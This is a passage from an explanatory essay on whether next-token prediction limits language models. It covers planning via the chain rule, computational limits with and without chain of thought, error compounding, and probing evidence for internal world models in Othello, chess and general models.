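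Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks this comparison is slightly off. He compares evolution to the AI companies, which design systems that learn, and next-token prediction to the way the brain learns during a lifetime. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. A child might learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But an adult doing a sum isn't thinking about prediction or reproduction. Alexander argues that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are confusing the process that shaped a system with what the system then does.

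He is right about the confusion, and the comparisons don't need to be close to refute the fourth step. If "simple objectives only produce simple mechanisms" is a general rule, one exception refutes it, and the human brain is an exception.

The comparisons are much weaker as evidence that language models have complex minds, or any particular ability. The pressure to reproduce led to bacteria and grass as well as to humans, and people notice the human case because they are human. Someone who knew only the objective could not have predicted which lineage would learn to do algebra.

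Evolution and training also differ greatly. Nolfi points out that evolution works on populations over very long periods, through variation and selection, while training adjusts a single network. Hussain and colleagues concede that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have favoured abilities that prediction does not. An animal's actions also affect what happens to it next, whereas the text in pretraining stays the same whatever the model predicts, which matters more to whether a model develops goals than to whether it learns arithmetic.

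The comparison with the brain also has problems. Predictive coding is an influential theory, but it isn't an established account of everything the brain learns. Even if it is correct, brains do more than predict. They start with evolved structure, respond to hunger and pain, and move the body to find things out. Human intelligence might depend on those additions. If so, it would tell us little about what prediction achieves without them.

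So the comparisons remove a reason to think that language models can't plan or model the world, but they don't give a reason to think that they do. Millière and Buckner argue that a model's architecture, objective, size and training data are often not enough to settle such questions. Good performance isn't enough either. They cite the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a vast store of prepared ones.

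Anyone who claims that a model has a particular ability should be able to support the claim with probes and interventions, preferably on problems the model could not have memorised. The addition and line-break studies did much of this for two narrow skills. Ruling out the ability for every next-token predictor would require showing that no network that works this way can do the necessary computation. The most promising starting points are the argument's other premises, that the model writes one token at a time and uses a fixed amount of computation for each.

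## Does writing one token at a time limit what can be computed?

Some critics worry that because a language model writes one token at a time, it can't look ahead, it gets no extra time for hard choices, and its errors build up. If any of these problems is as serious as it sounds, it would limit what the model can do no matter how well it is trained.

### Can a model choose a word to suit what comes later?

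Take any process that produces texts, including a writer who plans every sentence in full before writing it down. The process gives each possible text some probability. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of a two-token text is the probability of its first token times the probability of its second token given the first. The same step adds a third token, then a fourth, and so on up to n:

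P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and every factor on the right is a next-token probability. So for any planner, some next-token predictor writes each text exactly as often as the planner does, and nobody could tell the two apart by reading their output.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) test models on the opening "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose a writer picks the noun first, choosing "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with 0.2, and then adds the right article. A next-token predictor must output the article first. To match the writer, it must give "an" a probability of 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and "a" a probability of 0.2. After "an", it must give "accountant" 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875 and "auditor" 0.125. It then writes "an accountant" with probability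 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, as the writer does.

The right probability for "an" therefore depends on a word that comes later. In general, the correct probability of a next token is the combined probability of all the texts that continue with it, divided by the combined probability of all the texts that share the opening. A perfect next-token predictor takes the whole future of the text into account. (Whether real models get "an" right by holding "accountant" in their activations is a question for experiments.)

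Training can also reward a network for preparing in advance, as when a model counts characters long before the end of a line. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention. When the training program calculates how each weight affects the loss at token 20, it traces the effect back through attention to token 5 and adjusts the computation done there too.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much it matters that the loss at one token can change what the network computes at earlier ones. Their "myopic" training blocks this influence. They first used an artificial task with a random number at each position. The network usually had to output the current number, but occasionally it had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. Computing ten sines at once is hard for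 a small network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. Even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time, ordinary training reached a scaled loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network was computing the sines early.

On English text, the benefit was much smaller. A GPT-2-sized network reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a network with no access to earlier tokens reached only 5.33. Most of what a small model uses from earlier positions in the text seems to be information it had already computed there to predict the very next token. But the benefit of preparation grew with model size in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

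*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a more general reason why next-token training should produce coherent text. Suppose a model's stories sometimes bring dead characters back without explanation, and a simple program can detect this by examining the next k tokens. Making the flagged continuations less likely would bring the model's stories closer to real ones, and so reduce its next-token loss. If a somewhat larger network can't reduce the loss much further, the model can't have many flaws that such a program would detect. The network's size has to grow with k, but not with the length of the document.

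This proof covers recurrent networks, an older design, and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. It concerns k tokens that follow a genuine opening, rather than a long opening that the model wrote itself. The bound on the network's running time also grows extremely fast with k.

Similarly, the chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that a network can compute them. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the example of finding the probability that a text will end in the word "love", which means adding up the probabilities of all the texts that do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and ten tokens still to write, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations. The paper points out that no known method avoids this difficulty in general. A network can only approximate such sums, using a limited amount of computation.

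### Is a fixed amount of computation enough?

Theorems support Kambhampati's objection about hard searches when the model must answer immediately. All the work within a layer happens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can do in sequence before it outputs a token.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier proofs that transformers that answer immediately after reading the input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems using simple logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote, in a number of layers that stays fixed as the input grows. A recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought in the same class. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain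 of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a tighter limit for transformers whose arithmetic has a fixed number of digits, which cannot even take a majority vote over inputs of arbitrary length.

Suppose a prompt lists hundreds of shuffles of five cups and asks for the cups' final order. Each shuffle acts on the order left by the previous ones, so the work is harder to divide up than summing a list of numbers, which can be added in any order. Most complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for shuffle lists of every length. Nobody has proved this, and the theory doesn't give the list length at which a particular network would fail.

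The limit changes if the model writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so a result from the top layer goes back into the first layer. With the cups, the model can write down the new order after every shuffle, so it only has to work out one shuffle in each pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much this helps for different numbers of written tokens, where n is the length of the input:

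| Tokens written before the answer | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Little more, if anything |
| About n | About 1,000 | Also the cups problem, and any other that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
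| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their proof shows how a slightly idealised transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. Li and colleagues also prove that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Roughly, it writes down the output of one gate at a time. They also trained small transformers on problems such as repeated squaring and combining shuffles. Quite shallow networks succeeded when they wrote out the steps, whereas networks that didn't needed a very large number of layers or failed altogether.

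These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that next-token training will find them. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) addresses training. It considers linear predictors, which score each possible next token using only a weighted sum of the input. A linear predictor can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. But it can if it first writes an intermediate token, which is 1 if x + y is more than 1.5 and 0 otherwise. It then calculates x + y − 2 × (the intermediate token) and outputs 1 if the result is more than 0.5.

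Malach proves that even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable set of training texts for that function. Next-token training helps because the learner has to predict every intermediate step in the text, so it gets feedback on each step and not just on the answer. In one of his experiments, a simple network without attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers about as well as a transformer nine times its size. However, the training text has to show the intermediate steps, and there may have to be a great many of them.

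Kambhampati's objection holds for a model that has to reply in one word, but not for all next-token predictors, because a model that does a fixed amount of computation per token can still write more tokens for harder problems. It can write 50 tokens for an easy problem and 50,000 for a hard one, much as DeepSeek's model learned to write longer solutions during reinforcement learning. The remaining objection is mostly about how much computation is needed, since Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical for many problems. Kambhampati's tests of GPT-4 are still evidence about that model.

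### Texts that are easy to check but hard to predict

Writing more steps doesn't remove every limit. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) describes texts that consist of a logical formula followed by a solution. For the formula "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", a solution lists a value for each letter that makes the whole formula true, such as A true, B true, C false and D true. A finished text is easy to check by putting the values into the formula and seeing whether it comes out true.

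Predicting the text, however, can be hard. Suppose a model has read the formula and must give the probability that A is true. The correct probability is above zero only if at least one solution has A true, so a model that always got this right could be used to determine whether any given formula has a solution. A formula with 100 letters has about 10 to the power of 30 possible combinations of values, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

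Lin and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no next-token model of reasonable size can get all these probabilities even approximately right. More data and longer training wouldn't help. A chain of thought of reasonable length wouldn't either, because the model would then be quickly solving a problem that almost all experts believe has no quick solution. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result about adding a rule to an existing model. Some rules are so simple that a program can quickly check whether a text obeys them, but no efficient next-token model can write all the texts that obey them and no others.

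The difficulty comes from the order of the text, which gives the formula before the values that satisfy it. An author who picks the values first can easily write a formula to suit them. Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors is hard to predict for the same reason. Lin and colleagues show that a next-token model can also avoid the problem by writing the values first, as hidden text, and then the formula. This works only when the model makes up the formula itself, because if a user supplies one, the model has to search for values that satisfy it.

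For some kinds of text, looking ahead takes little computation. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes generators that turn random numbers into texts so that a larger number never gives an alphabetically earlier text. All the texts that begin with "an" then come from one unbroken range of numbers. A program can find the ends of this range without listing the texts, by repeatedly halving the interval it searches. The length of the range gives the probability that a text begins with "an".

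Finding the most probable text can be hard even with perfect next-token probabilities. Suppose the financial-records sentence continues with "a bookkeeper" 40% of the time, "an accountant" 25%, "an auditor" 20% and "an actuary" 15%. The most likely ending is "a bookkeeper", but software that always takes the most likely next token will choose "an", because the three "an" endings total 60%, and end up with "an accountant". *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that in general each next-token step can be quick to compute while the most probable whole text remains hard to find.

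These limits are the part of the computational argument that holds up. They are weak evidence that language models can't plan, because people and ordinary computer programs have no quick way to solve the hardest formulas either. Lin and colleagues also consider models that score whole texts instead of predicting tokens. Those models can easily check a solution against its formula, but they can't generate text efficiently.

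### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's best-known argument against writing one token at a time is a short calculation. Suppose that at each token a model has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer less than 0.01% of the time. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025.

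Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind the formula: that the chance of an error is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that recovery from an error is impossible. Nothing in the formula is specific to neural networks, so it would apply equally to a person typing a long proof.

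The chance of an error varies from token to token. Most tokens in a long answer complete a word, repeat a name or follow from grammar, and a good model almost never gets them wrong. If a 10,000-token solution contains only 20 risky choices, each with a 1% chance of failure, it succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Picture a model that is either on track or off track. At each token, it goes off track with probability 0.001, as before, but if it is already off track, it gets back on with probability 0.05. In the long run, departures and returns must balance:

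0.001 × (share of time on track) = 0.05 × (share of time off track)

The model therefore spends 50 times as long on track as off, or about 98% of the time, whether it writes 1,000 tokens or a million. A typical lapse lasts 20 tokens. If the recovery rate were only 0.0001, the share of time on track would eventually fall to about 9%. This share depends on the recovery rate, which LeCun's formula sets to zero.

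If a model writes a wrong sum, then corrects it and gives an acceptable final answer, the text never left the set of correct answers. This is true even if, as a defender might reply, recovery is impossible by definition because an answer that has left the set can't return to it. On this reading, e counts only the mistakes that the model never corrects, so how often it picks a wrong token is a poor guide to e. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also rules out recovery by definition in a newer version of the argument. It compares the output with one reference text, using a distance measure that can never shrink as the texts get longer, so a later correction can't make up for an earlier mistake.

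Miranda proposes to settle the matter by fitting both models to success rates at different lengths. In the test, a mathematical proof checker such as Lean would reject invalid steps so that the language model could go back and try again. Miranda's essay reports no results.

Models are not always good at correcting themselves without such a checker. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), growing evidence suggests that self-correction with no outside signal is fundamentally limited. In the paper's own tests, weaker models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than a stronger one did, perhaps because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to fix. Revision can also spoil a correct answer, so *Correction and Corruption* (2026) tracks how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. If each revision fixed 30% of wrong answers and broke 10% of right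 ones, a model that started at 90% accuracy would drop to 84% after one revision and approach 75% after many.

Dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not always help the model either, because an early mistake may make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a simple version in which the error rate at each step rises with the number of errors expected so far. If each expected error adds 0.01 to the next step's error rate, an initial rate of 0.1% nearly triples after 100 steps. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has fitted the sketch to data.

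Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

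The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models did better with long, correct histories, but histories full of errors still made them less accurate. We would expect this of a next-token predictor, since a text with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another. The critics' worry is justified here, and the real pattern is worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because the formula assumes a constant error rate.

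However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the models aim to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or that removing their reasoning from earlier turns helped. These models still wrote one token at a time, so writing that way can't have caused the effect.

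Written reasoning also let models do many more steps within a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more, couldn't reliably add up more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If GPT-5's errors were constant and independent, that would imply about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. (Addition is an easy case, because a network can in theory do much of it in parallel.)

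Sinha and colleagues also draw an encouraging conclusion from LeCun's formula. When a model's accuracy on each step is already high, a small gain greatly increases the length of task it can finish. With a constant step accuracy of p, the number of steps a model can do with an even chance of success is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

Researchers who train robots and self-driving cars to copy experts have studied the same problem for years. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that has only seen situations the expert got into. One mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. With a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each of 100 steps, it makes about five mistakes on average if it never recovers, compared with 0.1 if it recovers at once. In the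 worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. Teacher forcing puts a language model in this position, because the preceding text is always correct during pretraining. (Teacher forcing can also stop a model from learning a skill at all, which is a separate problem.) Reinforcement learning helps by training the model on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes.

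Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying an expert can work much better than this worst case. They analyse learners trained with the logarithmic loss, as language models are. By the chain rule, a low enough total loss makes the learner's whole sequences close to the expert's, not just its single steps. If the two produce any given set of texts with probabilities that differ by at most 2 percentage points, the same limit applies to their chances of producing a correct text, however long the texts are. They also prove that the number of examples needed for a given chance of success doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, as long as the learner can match the expert exactly and longer tasks don't require a more complicated learner. Real language models may not meet those conditions, but the result shows that training on correct next tokens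 doesn't by itself make failure on long answers inevitable.

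## Can prediction produce an internal model of the world?

Suppose two detective stories have the same final scene up to a certain word, but in one of them the butler died ten pages earlier. The next word may be equally easy to guess in both, but the stories will soon diverge, and a model that has lost track of whether the butler is alive will predict one of them badly. In general, an accurate predictor must distinguish between two passages if they imply different continuations, and the difference is often a fact that the recent text doesn't mention. Next-token training therefore rewards a network for keeping track of such facts, which is the main theoretical reason to expect this training to produce a world model.

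### The same next token, different futures

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, make this argument precise with simple processes that have hidden states. One process writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts reading partway through has to work out which stage it has reached:

| Digits read so far | What the process will write next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | If it is 0, the digit after that |
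|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random digit | 50% | Certainly 0 |
| 10 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability | 50% | Certainly 1 |

A network could treat "01" and "10" as the same without making its prediction of the next digit any worse, because the right prediction is the same after both. Its prediction of the digit after that would be less accurate.

An ideal reader holds a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every token by Bayes' rule:

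new belief in state j = Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(write this token and move to j | state i) ÷ P(this token)

If there are three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one state. For some processes, the points that an ideal reader can reach form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of one of these processes. They then tried to express each ideal belief as a weighted sum of the model's activations. They found the fractal in a two-dimensional plane within the space of the 64 activations. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it held up when they fitted the weights on 20% of the data and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone had not produced the fractal.

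Another process in the paper generates two random digits and then their "exclusive or". An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 means a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). So the network, trained only to predict the next token, had kept information that mattered only for later ones.

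These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the study included no interventions. The theory is also weaker for transformers. It proves that, to predict as well as possible, a recurrent network must keep all the information relevant to the future, because it has to carry everything it remembers forward in a state of fixed size. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it might work out the process's hidden state only when a prediction depends on it.

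### A board from a list of moves

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A game's transcript lists the squares where the players moved, but a disc may change colour many times after it is placed, so a network can't copy the current board from the text.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token. The training data contained no description of the rules or of the board's grid layout. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves. A second version, trained on a much smaller collection of championship games,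 made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version after removing every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, a quarter of all possible games. This version still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on sequences that weren't in its training data.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The probes should have done nearly as well on the untrained network if they had been reconstructing the board themselves, even though they were powerful and nonlinear.

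To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations partway through a run until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is a strong answer to the objection that a probe may find information the network doesn't use. It also makes a memorised list of situations an unlikely explanation, since no training game contained the unreachable boards.

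However, simpler linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, never got below a 20% error rate. These probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. This makes sense for Othello, because the rules are the same for both players. When they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

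This also made the interventions much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations, and errors fell from 2.72 per position to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. A linear probe can do very little computation, so these results make it even less likely that the board exists only in the probe.

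The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, most of which may be legal, a shortcut might be enough. Editing the board still changed the moves in these positions, so the network seems to use both methods. (In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues find other signs that such world models can be patchy.)

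Later work has shown that the result doesn't depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. All seven learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar.

Othello-GPT partly meets LeCun's stricter definition of a world model, which requires predicting the result of an imagined action. If someone adds a possible move to the transcript, the network computes the board that would follow. But it does this for one game with fixed rules, and these experiments don't show that it compares the results of different moves.

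### Chess and the skill of the players

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already proposed board games as a test, because researchers know the exact state of the board after every move. Chess also has a huge supply of human games. These were useful because Nanda and colleagues had poor results from the Othello network trained on human games, which left open whether a clear world model forms only when the training data are artificial.

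Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the Othello network had been trained on too few games. He trained a transformer with 50 million weights on 16 million games from the website Lichess, predicting one character of the transcript at a time. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, all differed from every training game by the tenth turn. Linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

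Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and deleted it from the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. Without the edit, 40.5% of the model's moves were legal on a board missing that piece, mostly because the model kept moving it. With the edit, 92.0% were. Some of the edited model's moves were illegal on the real board because they put another piece on the square the model now represented as empty. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct in the activations.

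The model also learned to estimate the players' skill, which no transcript stated. This estimate helps it predict the next move, because stronger and weaker players choose different moves. A probe could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. The skill estimate affects what the model writes, as its representation of the board does. When Karvonen shifted the activations towards "high skill" in games that began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. He suggests that the random moves had made the model predict unskilled play.

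### Do the results carry over to ordinary language models?

A critic could accept all the Othello and chess results and still doubt that general language models do anything similar. The rules of these games never change, the transcript determines the whole board, and the networks trained only on games, with millions of examples. Ordinary text, however, leaves most things out, and a reader may meet a particular situation only once.

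In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 9 billion weights, without further training. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q ...") generated by a process with hidden states. The team designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. A model had to infer from the prompt both how the process behaved and which state it was in.

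The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four process families, the activations gave a better estimate of these beliefs than the correct next-token probabilities did.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief at the last ten letters. The models' predictions then fit the new belief, often about as closely as the original predictions had fit the true one. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This extends the evidence that models use the information they encode from specialised networks to general language models. However, a belief includes the information needed to predict the next token, and the edits may have worked through that information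 alone. It is still unknown whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. The processes were also unusually predictable, and sequences of letters are very different from stories.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in text closer to ordinary prose. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, it had a 95% chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. A language model wrote the text while each state pushed the model's activations in a different direction, slightly changing its choice of words. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million weights on this text.

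A probe of the new model identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was produced. Much of the probe's accuracy came from recognising how each state affected the words. A control model trained on text where the variable could jump to any other state still reached 52%. The remaining difference seems to come from learning how the variable moves, because it vanished before the first move in each document, where that knowledge doesn't help.

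There is much less evidence for ordinary prose. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the activations of pretrained language models for similar shapes and found only one candidate that passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a running count of the characters in a line, and Gurnee and colleagues changed its line breaks by editing that count. This is a clear but simple case of hidden state in a commercial model.

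Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that language models don't always work like Othello-GPT. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, they gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then had them complete "Box 1 contains the". If the models had updated a representation of all the boxes as they read, probes at that point should have located every object.

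In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every object were right for less than 30% of the objects the text had mentioned. Probes that tested only whether an object was in Box 1 were right nearly 90% of the time. The model gathered the relevant facts from the earlier text once it was clear which box mattered. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, also did not track the boxes step by step.

Attention lets a model assemble the state it needs on demand, which limits what we can infer from the board games. The models probably differ because any part of an Othello board may affect which moves are legal next, so training constantly rewards having the whole board ready. In the box task, the text names every object, and the answer depends on one box. Tang's models represented the state of that box, so they had a world model in a limited sense, but it was partial and assembled on demand, and their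 handling of removals was fragile.

### Is a map in the activations more than stored association?

Language models also learn about the world outside the prompt. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama-2 base models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the predictions had an R² of 0.91. Probes also did well at predicting when historical figures died (0.84) and when songs, films and books came out (0.89). They did poorly on locations within New York City (0.36), many of which are obscure.

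Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. The activations might record only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn where the countries are. It could then put every French town in the middle of France and look quite accurate. To check, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself, so random guessing would score 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually placed the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right position. They considered this only weak evidence for a map, because regional groupings larger than countries might produce the same result.

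In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked on that type, so the models don't seem to have a separate, unrelated map for each type. Nonlinear probes were barely better than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting random words before a place's name made the probes' predictions worse.

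Their interventions were narrower than those on the board games. In one, they set a single "time neuron" in the 7-billion-weight model to different values, which changed the decade it predicted for a song, film or book after "was written in 19". In another, they switched off a "space neuron", which made the model worse at predicting words such as "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in". The model therefore uses some of this information to complete factual sentences, but these experiments don't show that it reasons with a map, for example by working out which of two cities lies on the way to a third.

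Recent work explains how such maps could arise from patterns in word use. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February appear together about as often as November and December. They prove that in simple models of word meaning this pattern places the 12 months on a circle, the same arrangement researchers have found in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other patterns, including the chords in Bach's chorales.

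The circle comes from statistics about which words occur together, but it survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They argue that an underlying variable, here the time of year, affects many other words too. A network could recover the order of the months from what people write about snow, harvests and holidays. Associations between words can reflect the structure of the thing they describe, so the critics' contrast between learning associations and learning a model of the world does not always hold.

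Testing whether models use such structure to reason requires different experiments, preferably with situations they can't have stored. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama model descriptions such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for "above", "left" and so on. Adding one of these directions changed the model's answer to match in 74.3% of cases, though in only 5% for "behind". This is modest evidence because they made the change just before the model answered, so they may have made the word "above" more likely without changing any internal model of the scene.

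*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the reasoning itself. When a model had to follow a spatial program, replacing its middle-layer activations with those for a different spatial state shifted its answers towards the path that would follow from that state. Changing activations in the final layers had little effect, which is hard to explain if the intervention merely made a particular word more likely. Removing the most important spatial features also reduced accuracy, by 29% on questions about orientation and 14.5% on the spatial programs, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

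Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could infer relationships that the text did not state. For example, if A is north of B and B is north of C, then A is north of C. Models with more than about 10 billion weights could make inferences of this general kind, even about things with made-up names, which they could not have learned about in training. Qin and colleagues also implanted "false memories" by altering the activations that linked the items, and this changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways.

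The critics are partly right about how the models did it. The models mostly stored links between pairs of items and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing every item on one overall map. But combining links to reach a conclusion that nobody has written down is more than recalling an association.

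## Why can accurate predictors still get the world wrong?

A network that gave exactly the right set of possible next tokens after every possible text would have captured all the rules of the world behind those texts, but one that is right 99% of the time may have captured almost none of them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and always gives each column a one-in-seven probability makes only legal predictions on more than 99% of possible boards, because no move is illegal until a column fills up.

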